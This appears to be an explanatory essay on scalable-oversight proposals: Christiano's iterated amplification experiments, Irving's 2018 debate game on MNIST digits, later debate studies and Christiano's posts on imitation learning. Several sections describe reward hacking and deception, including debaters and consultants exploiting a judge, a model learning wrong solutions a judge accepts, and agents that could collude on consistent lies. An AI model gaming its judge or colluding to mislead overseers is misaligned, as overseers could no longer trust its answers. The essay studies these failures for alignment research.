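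The trained X answers in one pass through the network and need not follow H's method. In the example, item 1 belongs to a loop of five, so 13 moves end at the same item as 3. A network that receives the whole permutation could in principle exploit this, though H's rule doesn't use loops. Christiano and colleagues say only that X may learn heuristics that treat a problem as a whole. They consider this freedom important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering them together.

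The shortest path task needs a cleverer rule. If an edge leads directly from x to y, H learns this from a primitive question and answers 1. Otherwise H asks X for the first point on the shortest path from x to y, checks that an edge leads from x to that point, asks X for the distance from there to y, and adds one. If there is no such edge, H answers "?", a special symbol for inconsistent or inconclusive results.

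The remaining question, which point comes first on the way from x to y, has no obvious smaller version, so H asks X the same question. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x. It discards any candidate that isn't next to x. If both remain, H asks X how far each one is from y and picks the closer one.

X thus supplies both the guess and the estimate by which H judges it, and both are worthless at the start of training. Learning can start because H recognises a direct edge without help. X learns which points are one step apart, so H and X together begin to prefer a neighbour that is one step from the destination. As X learns that preference, its answers about points two steps apart become more reliable, and the improvement can spread to longer distances in the same way. Evans and colleagues compare the procedure to a standard recursive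 rule, in which the shortest distance from s to t is found by adding the distance from s to each neighbour of t to the length of the last step, and taking the smallest sum. H compares only two neighbours at a time and relies on X to retain the better one.

### Learning from a team that starts out useless

X starts with random weights, so at first the team is in effect H alone, and most of its answers are noise. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a podcast interview from the same month, Christiano said he expected the human's share of the work to shrink until very little was left.

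In permutation powering, H can work out squares and cubes from primitive questions, and X learns to copy those answers. H and X together can then compute the 4th to 7th powers, because these require nothing harder than a cube from X. Once X has learned these, the two can compute the 8th to 15th powers. Two more rounds extend the range to the 63rd power.

In the actual program the stages overlap, though OpenAI's announcement describes them as a sequence from small tasks to larger ones. Questions about high powers appear from the start, and X trains on worthless answers to them until better ones are available. The program discards each question-answer pair after using it about ten times, so the worthless answers don't stay in the data for long.

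Christiano and colleagues plotted the accuracy of X and the team separately for easy and hard powers. X was always less accurate than the team it was imitating, though usually only a little. The team was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X was at the next easier level, because the team needed several correct answers from X to produce one of its own.

X's errors could compound quickly. If X answers 95 per cent of 6th powers correctly, its errors are independent, and everything else works perfectly, the team answers about 90 per cent of 13th powers correctly. If X then copied the team exactly and never improved at the lower levels, the figure would fall to 81 per cent for 26th powers and 66 per cent for 52nd powers. In the experiments X did keep improving at the lower levels, and as its errors there disappeared, so did most of the errors that depended on them. This improvement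 could start from squares and cubes because the team's answers to those never depended on X.

Another risk is that X helps make its own training data, so if one batch of bad examples makes X worse, X makes the next batch worse too. To reduce this risk, the researchers gave the team a version of X whose weights were a running average over roughly the last 1,000 batches of training, which changes more slowly than the current version. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable, and it didn't noticeably slow learning. The averaging is a mild version of one of Christiano's defences for the collapsed plan, which was to have H consult an older copy of the agent.

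Christiano had worried that small chances of failure would grow along the chain, but the experiments did not test what happens when the overseer makes mistakes, because the hand-written H always followed its rules correctly. *Usable implementation of IDA available* reports that Christiano published the code, and Richard Möhn used a modified version to study an overseer that sometimes fails. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, a February 2020 report, Möhn found that X learned to be more reliable than the team training it.

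One possible explanation is that random errors partly cancel out. If a team is right nine times out of ten and scatters its mistakes over many wrong answers, the best prediction is still the right answer. Consistent mistakes, such as those caused by a person's blind spot, would not cancel out, because X would learn them like any other rule. Möhn also warned that such a small model on such easy tasks yields few insights, and that errors in the experiments made several of the other results useless.

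### A small network and growing puzzles

X was a Transformer with minor changes. Six layers processed the context, and three more answered questions about it. The layers passed vectors of 512 numbers to one another. A rough count from these dimensions gives just under 30 million weights for the nine layers. H' was a similar but smaller model that received only the sequence of questions and answers, not the context. Both models could copy symbols from their input directly into their output.

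Most of the work of answering a question usually goes into understanding the context, and many questions can share one context. Splitting X into a part that processes the context and a part that answers questions let the program process each context once, then reuse that work for up to 128 questions and all their subquestions. This made training about ten times faster.

In these puzzles, a context consisted of 8 to 128 facts, each 2 to 8 symbols long, with a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols. For most tasks the program named the 64 items with pairs of letters from a to h, since eight letters make exactly 64 pairs. Four letters in a row represented an edge from one point to another. X had to learn from its training what the letters stood for and what the questions meant. Evans and colleagues note that the researchers trained a fresh model for each puzzle, so none of this knowledge carried over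 from one to another.

Training X this way took 100,000 to 200,000 batches of 50 contexts each. For comparison, *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes training a pretrained language model with eight billion weights to call itself on parts of a task. The model learned to imitate a larger pretrained model, in 300 batches of 64.

Training began with contexts of size 8, and the program raised the maximum size a step whenever X reached 85 per cent accuracy, up to 64. At any point, half of the contexts had the current maximum size and the rest were generally smaller. Supervised learning also needed this gradual increase to learn the puzzles in a reasonable time, even though it was given all the correct answers, so amplification was not the reason for it.

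The 85 per cent measures how often X agreed with the team, not how often it was right, so the decision to move on to bigger puzzles leaked no correct answers into training. The program ignored "?" in this count, because X could easily learn to predict it without understanding anything. Correct answers did have some influence on the set-up, because the researchers had picked the learning rate and several other settings in early supervised learning experiments, where they had the right answers. Someone training X on a task without known answers couldn't pick settings this way, at least not on the task itself.

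### How much it cost

Christiano and colleagues compared X, the network trained by amplification, with a network that learned the same tasks from correct answers. They tested both on contexts that neither had trained on, a third of them at size 64, a third at size 8 and the rest in between. Amplification solved all five tasks "with at worst a modest slowdown", meaning that X needed somewhat more training steps. The researchers counted this as a success. They had never expected to beat supervised learning, because X had less information to learn from.

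Amplification also took about twice as much computation per question, because the program had to produce the labels. For each new pair, it called X and H' between 3 and 10 times, then trained X on the pair about 10 times, so producing a pair took about as much computation as training on it. The experiments took no longer by the clock, because one machine produced the data while another trained X.

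Amplification needed far less outside help than supervised learning. It required between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, while supervised learning required tens of millions of examples with correct answers. If a person spent one minute on each call, 24,000 calls would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. At the same pace, ten million answers would take more than eighty years of full-time work.

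The calls to H are only the examples that H' learns from. X learns from the far more numerous pairs that H' and X produce together, so amplification does not learn from a thousandth of the data. The paper gives no total for these pairs, but it can be estimated. By the end of training, each batch had 50 contexts with 64 or 128 questions apiece. If all 100,000 to 200,000 batches had been that large, X would have trained on between 320 million and 1.3 billion questions. Since the program used each pair about ten times, this comes to between 32 and 128 million different pairs. The true number must be lower, because many contexts were smaller, but it is probably still in the millions or tens of millions. X needed about as much training as the supervised network did, but amplification needed fewer examples from outside.

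This saving matters a lot if the outside source is a person, but hardly at all if it is a program. The saving also depends on how hard H is to imitate. To stand in for H in permutation powering, H' has to learn to halve a binary number and to repeat a question with a new item in it. A person would be much harder to imitate, which is why the paper mentions "a high-quality language model". Christiano and colleagues still expected learning to divide a problem to take much less training than learning to solve it, because dividing it is strictly easier than solving it without X's help.

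That argument is reasonable, but it compares two tasks without estimating how large either one is. A network that has never seen a word of English would need an enormous number of transcripts before it could predict what a person would ask next about a bus timetable, and that person would have to spend time on each transcript. In the 2018 design, H' could learn this only from these transcripts.

### From permutations to public transport

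The researchers acknowledged these simplifications, the most serious of which is the hand-written H. They said the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks, or whether a network could learn the messy ways people would do it.

These results bear on Yudkowsky's objection that a loop without a score has nothing to keep it on course. X improved without one over several levels of difficulty, which in that respect favours Christiano. But the programmers had given H sound rules. If X is right about 6th powers, for example, H's rule gives the right 13th power, and repeating the rule introduces no errors. The experiments therefore tested only whether a network could learn to follow a method of dividing up problems that was already known to work. They couldn't test Yudkowsky's doubt that human thinking comes with such rules, because no human thinking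 went into the training.

The tasks also had known correct answers, which the researchers needed to tell whether amplification worked. Amplification is meant for tasks where nobody knows the correct answers, and there a high rate of agreement between X and the team wouldn't show whether both were right or both were wrong. This is still a problem. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) starts from the fact that language-model agents invent many subtasks for copies of themselves, with no ground truth for any of them.

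The experiments also simplified the choice of questions X practises on. These have to include every subquestion H might ask, as well as the questions people care about, or H will ask X for help with something it has never learned. In the experiments, the researchers could arrange this in advance. For permutation powering, they first chose at random how many binary digits k would have, between two and six, and then filled in the digits. A fifth of the questions were therefore about squares and cubes. If they had picked a number from 2 to 63 at random, squares and cubes would have made up 3 per cent of the questions, and more than half would have been about the hardest powers, which X can't learn until it has learned the easier ones. For a realistic task, Christiano and colleagues make the system's designer responsible for finding a suitable mixture.

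Evans and colleagues add that the tasks were unusually uniform. A shortest-path problem breaks down into smaller shortest-path problems, so X only has to be good at one kind of problem. They propose instead training a single model on many different ways of breaking problems down, such as those in high-school mathematics, where a question about a derivative might break down into expanding a polynomial, differentiating it and substituting a number.

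They also point out that the scheme can fail at the distillation step even if there is nothing wrong with H. In multiplication, for example, anyone can split 8 × 17 into 8 × 10 and 8 × 7, and a network could solve large multiplications by repeating such splits many times. But a small network of the simplest kind can't learn to multiply large numbers in one pass, even from correct answers, and learning from its own answers is generally harder. No network can compress every exponentially large tree of steps into a single step. Distillation may have to settle for an approximation, as in AlphaZero, whose network plays very well but not perfectly. A Transformer could learn all five tasks when given the answers, so the experiments couldn't show how often this problem would arise on other tasks.

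The intended use looks quite different from the puzzles. The paper's main example is comparing two designs for a city's public transport. H might begin with three subquestions: which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. To judge usefulness, H could ask which routes or groups of passengers each design would serve badly, how many people would use it, and how often it would break down. The cost divides into construction, maintenance and less tangible things such as disruption during the work. To estimate construction costs, one could look for comparable projects and ask how this project differs from them. Deciding how to weigh costs now against costs in thirty years leads to questions about interest rates and what else the city could do with the money.

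The list needn't be complete or efficient, as long as the answers help a copy of X judge the designs somewhat better. Some answers depend on facts and also on value judgments, such as how much risk a city should accept or whose journey matters most. No primitive question will settle these judgments. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X would learn them from the way H combines the answers, at the same time as it learned to make sophisticated decisions.

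Christiano and colleagues supported the claim that this would work with an analogy rather than evidence. Organisations often do much better than any one of their members, and in some ways copies of X should be easier to organise than people. Copies can work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel. They also have no careers or rivalries, because each has been trained only to solve the problem it is given. But this second advantage depends on training having worked. If X had learned to aim at something else, every copy would have the same wrong aim, and H would be relying on all of them at once. The paper left a convincing demonstration on real tasks to future work.

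## Debate as planned in May 2018: self-play agents and a trained judge

Amplification relies on H to ask the right subquestions. If H never thinks of the question that would expose a mistake, X learns the mistake. In debate, a second agent searches for mistakes and wins by finding them.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving, first author of the debate paper, described how the idea grew out of amplification. He had imagined an agent that answers questions, a module that explains the answers to people, and another module that explains the explanations. The series had no clear end and seemed very inefficient. After AlphaGo's success, Irving saw that each module could instead look for flaws in the previous module's output. This would turn the series into a two-player contest, which machine learning had turned out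 to be good at.

### Rules meant to favour honesty

Irving and colleagues call the two agents Alice and Bob. Each agent freely chooses its answer before the two exchange short statements, whereas a lawyer has a side to defend. Both may choose the same answer, and two good debaters often will if honesty is the best strategy.

An agent needs to refute only one of its opponent's points to win, whereas speakers in human competitive debating lose marks for every point they leave unanswered. Under the agents' rule, a short exchange can stand in for a huge tree of possible arguments, because each agent attacks wherever the other is weakest. The rule is less suitable for conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. For these, "AI safety via debate" suggests that agents state how confident they are in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if an agent has overstated it.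 In an online discussion of the paper, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that even a well-calibrated agent will overstate some of its points, and an opponent can put all its effort into finding the worst of them.

An agent may also say that it doesn't know, but it must then win the argument that the question is too hard to settle. Without this condition, "I don't know" would be a safe answer to every question.

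The design depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar's story has to fit everything the opponent might bring up and the opponent needs only one contradiction. Suppose Alice says that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong and that its first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge has never studied this kind of mathematics, so the two agents continue until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single inference. By then the judge may only have to decide whether a fourth statement follows from three that both agents accept, which is possible without knowing what all the words mean. Alice can't keep rejecting earlier statements, because by naming the *first* mistake she accepted everything before it. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy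 about whether a real person could judge such a debate well enough.

The formal argument for debate comes from complexity theory. If both agents play optimally, a judge who can check only simple claims can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. By judging answers directly, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Training can only approximate optimal play, so the result doesn't show that real agents would achieve this.

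### Learning to debate from nothing

Alice and Bob begin with random weights. Alice only has to be slightly better than random to beat Bob, and Bob then has to improve to beat her. Each agent's progress makes the other's task harder, so nobody has to arrange tasks from easy to difficult. Irving and colleagues pointed to self-play's success in Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2, and expected debate to benefit from further advances in these areas.

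A program can score a game of Go even when both players move at random, but two random debaters produce strings of meaningless symbols, and a person has no basis for choosing the more truthful one. In their argument about self-play, Irving and colleagues don't explain how the agents would progress from random symbols to sentences. Elsewhere in the paper, they mention that one could also train debaters on statements written by people, but they present this as a way to make debate more like amplification.

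Alice and Bob can share one set of weights, as the two sides do in AlphaZero's self-play. This keeps them evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. The agents could also share activations, the numbers a network computes internally. Bob would then see Alice's activations from earlier turns, so an intentional lie would be trivial to discover, though perhaps not to refute.

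Equal ability doesn't guarantee an equal chance of winning, since speaking first or last may be an advantage. Both agents could speak at the same time, or they could hold two debates and reverse the order in the second. Another option is to give one agent extra points, as Go gives the second player 6.5, but that requires a judge who scores the agents rather than just naming a winner.

The reward comes from the judge, but people are too slow to judge every debate. If training took a million debates and a person spent five minutes on each, judging would take about forty years of full-time work. The plan was therefore to train a reward model on a sample of human verdicts, much as Christiano and colleagues had done for the simulated backflip, and let it judge most debates. Irving and colleagues assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. If so, the reward model can be less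 capable and need less data than the debaters. Developers could check it by showing the same debates to the model and to people.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving said that a system would first learn to predict which side a person would choose. The debaters would then train against its predictions, using either tree search, as in AlphaGo, or ordinary reinforcement learning. He also agreed that the judge and the debaters would have to improve together. A reward model trained only on clumsy debates may misjudge skilful ones.

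A trained agent wouldn't have to debate every time someone used it. The first move in the game is to state an answer, and a user could stop there. Doing so assumes that training has made honest answers the best opening moves. For an important question, the agent could first play a thousand debates against itself, or the user could judge a few. The more cautious design in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) keeps the debate running after training, so that people accept one model's output only as long as the other finds no flaw in it.

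### The digit game

MIT Technology Review's news report on the proposal, *How can we be sure AI will behave?*, noted that debate between machines in ordinary language needed more sophisticated technology than existed in 2018. Irving and colleagues therefore tested the game on images. The debaters were supposed to be more capable than the judge, but few machines were more capable than people at anything worth debating, so the researchers gave the debaters more information than the judge instead. They also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs.

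The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black. Each judge was a small image-recognition network that was given only a few pixels of each image. Irving and colleagues trained the judges beforehand on randomly chosen non-black pixels, using the correct labels. They trained one judge on six pixels per image, for 30,000 batches of 128 examples, and another on four pixels, for 50,000 batches. On random pixels, the six-pixel judge classified 59.4 per cent of digits correctly and the four-pixel judge 48.2 per cent.

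Two players then saw the whole image. The honest player argued for the true digit, and the liar had to pick a different one. Both named their digits at the start, then took turns revealing one non-black pixel each until the judge had its four or six pixels. The players couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose which ones to show. At the end, the judge's network scored each of the ten digits, and the player whose digit scored higher won. In one sample game, the image is a 5 and Alice claims it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which a 6 would also have. Bob replies with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none, and the judge decides on 5.

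The liar could pick any of the nine wrong digits, so the researchers played nine games for each image, one for each possible lie. They counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded.

In another version, the liar didn't have to commit to a digit. The judge considered all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong one. The liar could start by suggesting a 3 and switch to an 8 if the honest player's pixels made that easier. The table gives the share of images on which the honest player won, which is also the judge's accuracy.

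| Pixels | Who moves first | Random pixels | Liar need not commit | Liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate with commitment raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four pixels and from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six. Without commitment, the gains were much smaller, and almost zero with four pixels when the honest player moved first. Commitment matters because it forces the liar to defend one claim however the game goes. It also reduces the advantage of moving last. With four pixels, the honest player gained 17 percentage points from moving last if the liar could change its claim, but only 3 if it couldn't.

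The judge's errors had no obvious pattern when it saw random pixels, but in debates the lies that fooled it mostly claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8, or that a 4 was a 9. The rule against revealing black pixels probably explains this. An 8 has white strokes where a 5 is black, and the honest player wasn't allowed to reveal those black pixels.

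### Players that never trained

In the digit game experiment, a program chose every move by tree search, with 10,000 simulated games, or rollouts, per move. The players didn't learn to play, although Irving said in the interview that "you train debaters" to choose the pixels.

The search itself came from AlphaGo Zero, without the network that guides it. AlphaGo Zero decides which moves to explore partly by a quantity proportional to

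P × √N / (1 + n),

where n is the number of times the search has tried a move, N is the total for all the moves in that position, and P is the probability that the trained network gives to the move. In the digit game, P was simply 1 divided by the number of non-black pixels, so the search began with no opinion about which pixels were useful.

Each simulated game ended with a verdict from the actual judge, so the players could find out how it would respond to thousands of combinations of pixels before showing it any. The search was slightly random, so a liar with nine chances per image would sometimes win by luck. To reduce this effect, the researchers averaged three runs of the search. With six pixels, one image and one order of play required 9 × 3 × 6 × 10,000, or about 1.6 million, simulated games. Without the averaging, the honest player won 83.8 per cent of the time with four pixels and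 87.7 per cent with six.

Irving and colleagues say this models the limit of debaters that make no errors in generalising from their training. A trained debater would have to choose good pixels for a digit it had never seen, using what it had learned from other games. The experiment shows that honesty usually wins this game when both sides play very well, but not whether two randomly initialised networks would learn to play that well. It also doesn't show whether they would become honest during training, because the researchers assigned the roles of honest player and liar.

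The experiment also left out the planned way of training the judge, in which a reward model would learn from people's verdicts on debates. The digit judge instead learned from correct labels, and its training included no pixels chosen to mislead it. Irving and colleagues kept it fixed during the games because training it along with the players would have required the right answers, which nobody has in the situations debate is meant for. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a design that accepts this requirement and trains the judge and debaters together on questions whose answers the experimenters know.

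*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a later reworking of the digit game, casts doubt on how much of the improvement came from debate. It divides each image into 36 squares and reveals four. The players again search instead of learning, but debate is now compared with "consultancy" as well as with random evidence. In consultancy, a single agent names a digit and picks all four squares. With a fixed judge, the consultant's answers became less accurate as it searched harder, because it found combinations of squares that fooled the judge. Debate largely prevented this, and at full strength its answers were between 5 and 23 percentage points more accurate than the consultant's, depending on the set of images.

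But the same fixed judge did almost as well with no players when its scores were averaged over every possible choice of four squares. Debate beat this average by at most 1.9 points on the handwritten digits and at most 2.9 on any set of images. When the judge was trained on the evidence the players showed it, debate had no meaningful advantage over consultancy. The 2018 players could also run the judge thousands of times before each move, while the comparison figures of 48.2 and 59.4 per cent came from running it once on one random set of pixels, so some of the gain may come from using the judge more often. An opponent does seem to protect a naive judge from manipulation, which is useful but a smaller benefit than the complexity argument implies.

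### Worries about self-play

Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why self-play should settle on optimal play. They feared that debaters might instead cycle between honesty and lying. Both debaters would learn to be honest and to point out lies. Once neither lied, they would get no practice at catching lies and would forget how. One of them would then start lying again and win for a while. A common remedy is to have agents also play against older versions of themselves, which in debate would still lie. The first AlphaGo did this, but its successors didn't need to, and the method doesn't always work.

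Even if training is stable, it will stop short of optimal play. The researchers hoped that two nearly optimal debaters would both try to be honest, even if they sometimes missed an argument, but admitted this was "far from a solid argument". When Dai raised this online, Irving replied that he wasn't satisfied with the picture of near-optimal debates either. He suggested thinking about debates of only two to four statements and using the lessons to write better instructions for judges.

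The payoff may also encourage bad behaviour. In Go, a player who is behind often starts a large and risky fight, since losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. A losing debater may likewise take risks. It might look for a subtle argument with a small chance of being decisive, which would be useful, or it might lie. A judge who awarded points on a scale could discourage such risks, but would have to provide more information than a simple verdict.

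Training a machine to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. The researchers considered rewarding both agents whenever both were honest. But the judge has no independent measure of honesty, so the agents could agree on a consistent set of lies and share the reward. The researchers therefore kept the game strictly competitive.

Later experiments give some idea of how serious these problems are, although their agents had already learned language before the debates began. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a single Google model both to solve mathematics problems and to argue that the solutions were wrong, with a weaker model as a fixed judge. The two roles shared their weights, as Irving and colleagues had proposed, but this wasn't enough to keep the game balanced. In early runs, the critic wrote longer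 and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour length.

Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting the critic to 150 words, and they trained the model at a quarter of the usual learning rate for stability. With these changes, the model trained by debate reached 74.7 per cent accuracy on new problems, compared with 72.6 per cent when the judge assessed solutions without a critic. It kept most of its improvement as training went on. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell. This supports the 2018 claim that an opponent can keep a judge useful against a stronger agent, though the researchers first had to adjust the rules by hand.

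Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report a worse outcome for a later variant of debate, in which one agent breaks up a claim and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. Honest agents do well in this game in theory, but the trained agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimating agent's weaknesses, or stopped saying anything informative. They were small models with about a billion weights, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones, but it is a case where a good equilibrium existed and training didn't find it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an open problem.

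### The price of arguing

Even if debate works, developers may prefer an unsafe system if debate produces a weaker one. An agent needs some of its capacity to argue well, and training it to debate takes more computation than training it to answer directly. Irving and colleagues offered three reasons for hope. First, other training methods also use extra networks that are not needed after training, such as the network that estimates future rewards in some kinds of reinforcement learning. Second, looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think, so a strong system might do it anyway. Third, people may not want answers that no one can explain, even if those answers are better on average.

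Some simple questions take many rounds to debate. Suppose Alice states the average height of everyone in the world. Bob can dispute the figure for one half of the population, then for half of that half, and so on until they reach one person. With eight billion people, this takes about 33 rounds. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving said it would be embarrassing if an elaborate safety scheme couldn't answer such a trivial question quickly. His solution for this case was to pick a person at random and penalise Alice by the square of the difference between her figure and that person's height. Her best strategy is then to state the true average straight away. He had only unresolved ideas for an agent that has learned from past weather to expect rain tomorrow but can't give a short argument for it.

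Debate's most direct competition would come from agents that learn without people. An agent might develop complex abilities, even if it is unsafe, by playing against itself in a simulated world that has little to do with human goals. Such a world can produce experience much faster than people can answer questions. A reward model reduces how much people have to judge, but Irving and colleagues thought debate might still struggle to compete. Their worry reflects the expectations of the time, when self-play in simulated games had produced the most impressive learning systems.

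### Two debaters and a judge, or one answerer and two imitators

Debate and amplification each have three parts, which do similar jobs in the two designs. Irving and colleagues describe amplification's parts as an answerer, a questioner and a checker. In the October experiments, X was the answerer, and a single network, H', was both the questioner and the checker.

| Job | Amplification | Debate |
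|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | The answerer learns to reproduce the team's answers | A debater learns by competing |
| Choose what to examine next | The questioner learns from people's subquestions | The opposing debater learns by competing |
| Decide the result | The checker learns from the way people combine subanswers | The judge is a person, or a reward model that learns from people's verdicts |

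The main difference is in the middle row. A questioner that imitates people asks what people would ask. Irving's example in the interview is a group of recruiters who don't want to be racist but are influenced by the names on job applications. They divide the decision into questions about education and experience, and none of them asks whether the name has affected their judgment. In a debate, the opposing agent can raise that question to help it win, and the judge only has to recognise that the objection is fair.

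Competition can also make a debate shorter. Suppose someone wants the best of 1,024 holiday destinations and can compare only two at a time. Amplification has to split the list in half ten times to get down to single places. In a debate, Alice names a place, Bob names a better one if there is one, and the judge compares the two. But this works only if Bob is strong enough to find the better place. In another of Irving's examples, Alice says there are no black swans. If one exists and Bob can't find it, Alice wins with a false claim.

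Christiano and colleagues instead emphasise that amplification gives each subquestion to an independent copy of X, which has learned to answer it as a standalone question, whereas in debate the answers come from agents that are each defending an answer to the main question. Christiano, an author of both papers, said in the online discussion that debate's chief advantage is how it chooses which subquestions to train on. A mistake deep in amplification's tree of questions may never come up in training, but a debater can steer the discussion towards it.

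Dai asked whether amplification requires more human expertise than debate. Designing a secure cipher, for example, requires trying to break it. H would seem to need a codebreaker's knowledge to divide up that work, while a debate judge only needs to recognise a successful attack. Christiano disagreed, arguing that H could ask X for two solutions, add a random one and keep the best of the three, which amounts to reinforcement learning by trial and error. He added that this would be dangerous in the same ways as reinforcement learning, and that a safer way of dividing up the task would be preferable.

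Either design can borrow from the other. A questioner could learn by competition, earning a reward for exposing inconsistencies in the answerer's replies, and debaters could start by learning from human statements. Amplification can also use reinforcement learning, with H asking subquestions to decide which of two answers is better. Irving thought it was too early to say which design would work better in practice.

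Debate as first proposed required much less imitation than amplification, because its reward model only had to read sentences and output a verdict, while amplification's questioner had to produce the sentences a person would. If judging is easier than debating, a fairly modest model of human judgment could train debaters far more capable than itself. In the interview, Irving said one of his concerns was that a system might have to reach human level before it could predict people's verdicts reliably. Developers would then have to build and align that system before they could begin to train the debaters.

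## Why imitating a person was thought harder than outperforming one

Amplification's H' has to produce the question a person would ask next, which seemed difficult for a machine in 2018. Several alignment researchers thought this might be harder than beating people at Go, because any imitator has to do a task the person's way, while a machine that only has to reach a goal can use any method that works.

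Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that simple kinds of imitation were already common, since programs for recognising objects, translating text and transcribing speech all learn to copy people who do those jobs. He thought such methods might stop working on harder tasks, and that developers would then replace them or add something else, but he didn't expect them to become dangerous.

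### The robot that drops the blocks

Christiano explained how imitation might stop working in *Against mimicry*, a post about a "copycat" AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. He thought the idea was more sensible than it first appears. If the user can't do the job alone, the AI can copy the user working with other AI systems, as in amplification. It can also use ordinary problem-solving methods, since a planning program may be the best way to predict which plan a person will choose. The main advantage is that a perfect copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do, so it won't plot to take over the world unless the user would.

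In practice, a machine imitating a person won't be perfect, because people and machines are good at different things. In Christiano's example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can drop them almost exactly as the person does.

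A standard measure of how far the robot's behaviour is from the person's is the KL divergence,

D(robot‖person) = Σ r(x) ln(r(x) / p(x)),

where r(x) and p(x) are the probabilities that the robot and the person produce the outcome x. It is zero if the two behave identically, and it grows when the robot often does things that the person rarely does.

| | Person | Robot that always fails | Robot that succeeds half the time |
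|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks the blocks in 3 seconds | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Stacks the blocks in 10 seconds | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Drops the blocks | 5% | 100% | 50% |
| D(robot‖person) | | 3.0 | infinite |

If the robot always fails, the sum has a single term, ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, even once in a million trials, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that. The best imitator by this measure therefore fails every time. Other natural measures give the same result. A robot that always fails does the same thing as the person in 5 per cent of trials, and any slow successes would lower that figure. Always failing also makes the robot hardest to tell apart from the person, because a single slow success identifies it as the robot.

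The divergence in the opposite direction, D(person‖robot), penalises the robot for failing to do things the person does. A program minimises this version when it learns to predict a person's actions from examples. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, preferred this version in his reply to Christiano's post in a 2019 forum discussion, *Just Imitate Humans?*. He argued that such a program would learn all of the person's abilities that it is capable of learning.

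This doesn't help the block robot. It can't stack the blocks in three seconds, so D(person‖robot) is infinite whatever it does. Suppose it could stack them that quickly in one attempt out of 100 and dropped them in the other 99. It would then get its best score by attempting a quick stack every time, despite all the drops, because stacking slowly wouldn't improve its score.

Cohen thought that wanting the robot just to get the blocks stacked amounted to wishing for safe general AI, which would be better than imitation if anyone had it. But the example undermines the main argument for imitation, which is the guarantee that the robot will only do what the teacher would do. The teacher wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the teacher never does, so that guarantee is neither available nor desirable. Christiano thought the sensible response was to go back to maximising something,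 such as a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour. Since maximisation has its own dangers, he also looked for a way to repair imitation.

### A person who works like the machine

The teacher can fix this by doing the task differently. If the teacher stacks the blocks in ten seconds, the robot can copy the teacher's successes as well as the failures, and the divergence can fall to zero.

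*Mimicry and meeting halfway*, another of Christiano's posts, turns this into a game with three players. Hugh is a person, Arthur is the AI in training, and Eva is a second AI that guesses which of them did a piece of work. Arthur and Hugh each try to pass for the other, but Hugh must always do the task properly. The game extends generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to detect them. The difference is that Hugh, who produces the genuine examples, tries to make them easy to copy.

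*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* illustrates what Hugh has to do with a video game example. Suppose Hugh sometimes collects a star, which Arthur can't learn to do. Eva learns the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human", and Arthur may then waste the whole game chasing stars, even if it could have scored as many points as Hugh without them. Once Hugh works out Eva's rule, he stops collecting stars. Eva then has to find another difference, and the process repeats until she can't tell Hugh from Arthur or one of the players gets stuck.

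If it works, Arthur learns to do whatever Hugh and Arthur can both do in the same way, which Christiano calls the "intersection" of their abilities. This may be much less than either can do alone. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way of moving. Arthur would need something like amplification to get beyond the intersection, and Christiano was unsure how often that would work. Hugh also has to understand Eva's judgments well enough to adapt to them, which may require Eva to explain them.

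Playing the game for every decision would take far too much of Hugh's time, so Arthur would normally act without it. Occasionally, the system would pause before Arthur acted and ask Hugh, who hadn't seen Arthur's choice, for an action that could pass for Arthur's. Eva would then guess which was which, and Arthur would gain a point if Eva guessed wrong and lose one if Eva guessed right. Arthur couldn't predict when this would happen, so it would have a reason to act like Hugh all the time. The game didn't reward Arthur for its effect on the world, so Christiano thought a carefully engineered catastrophe was much less likely.

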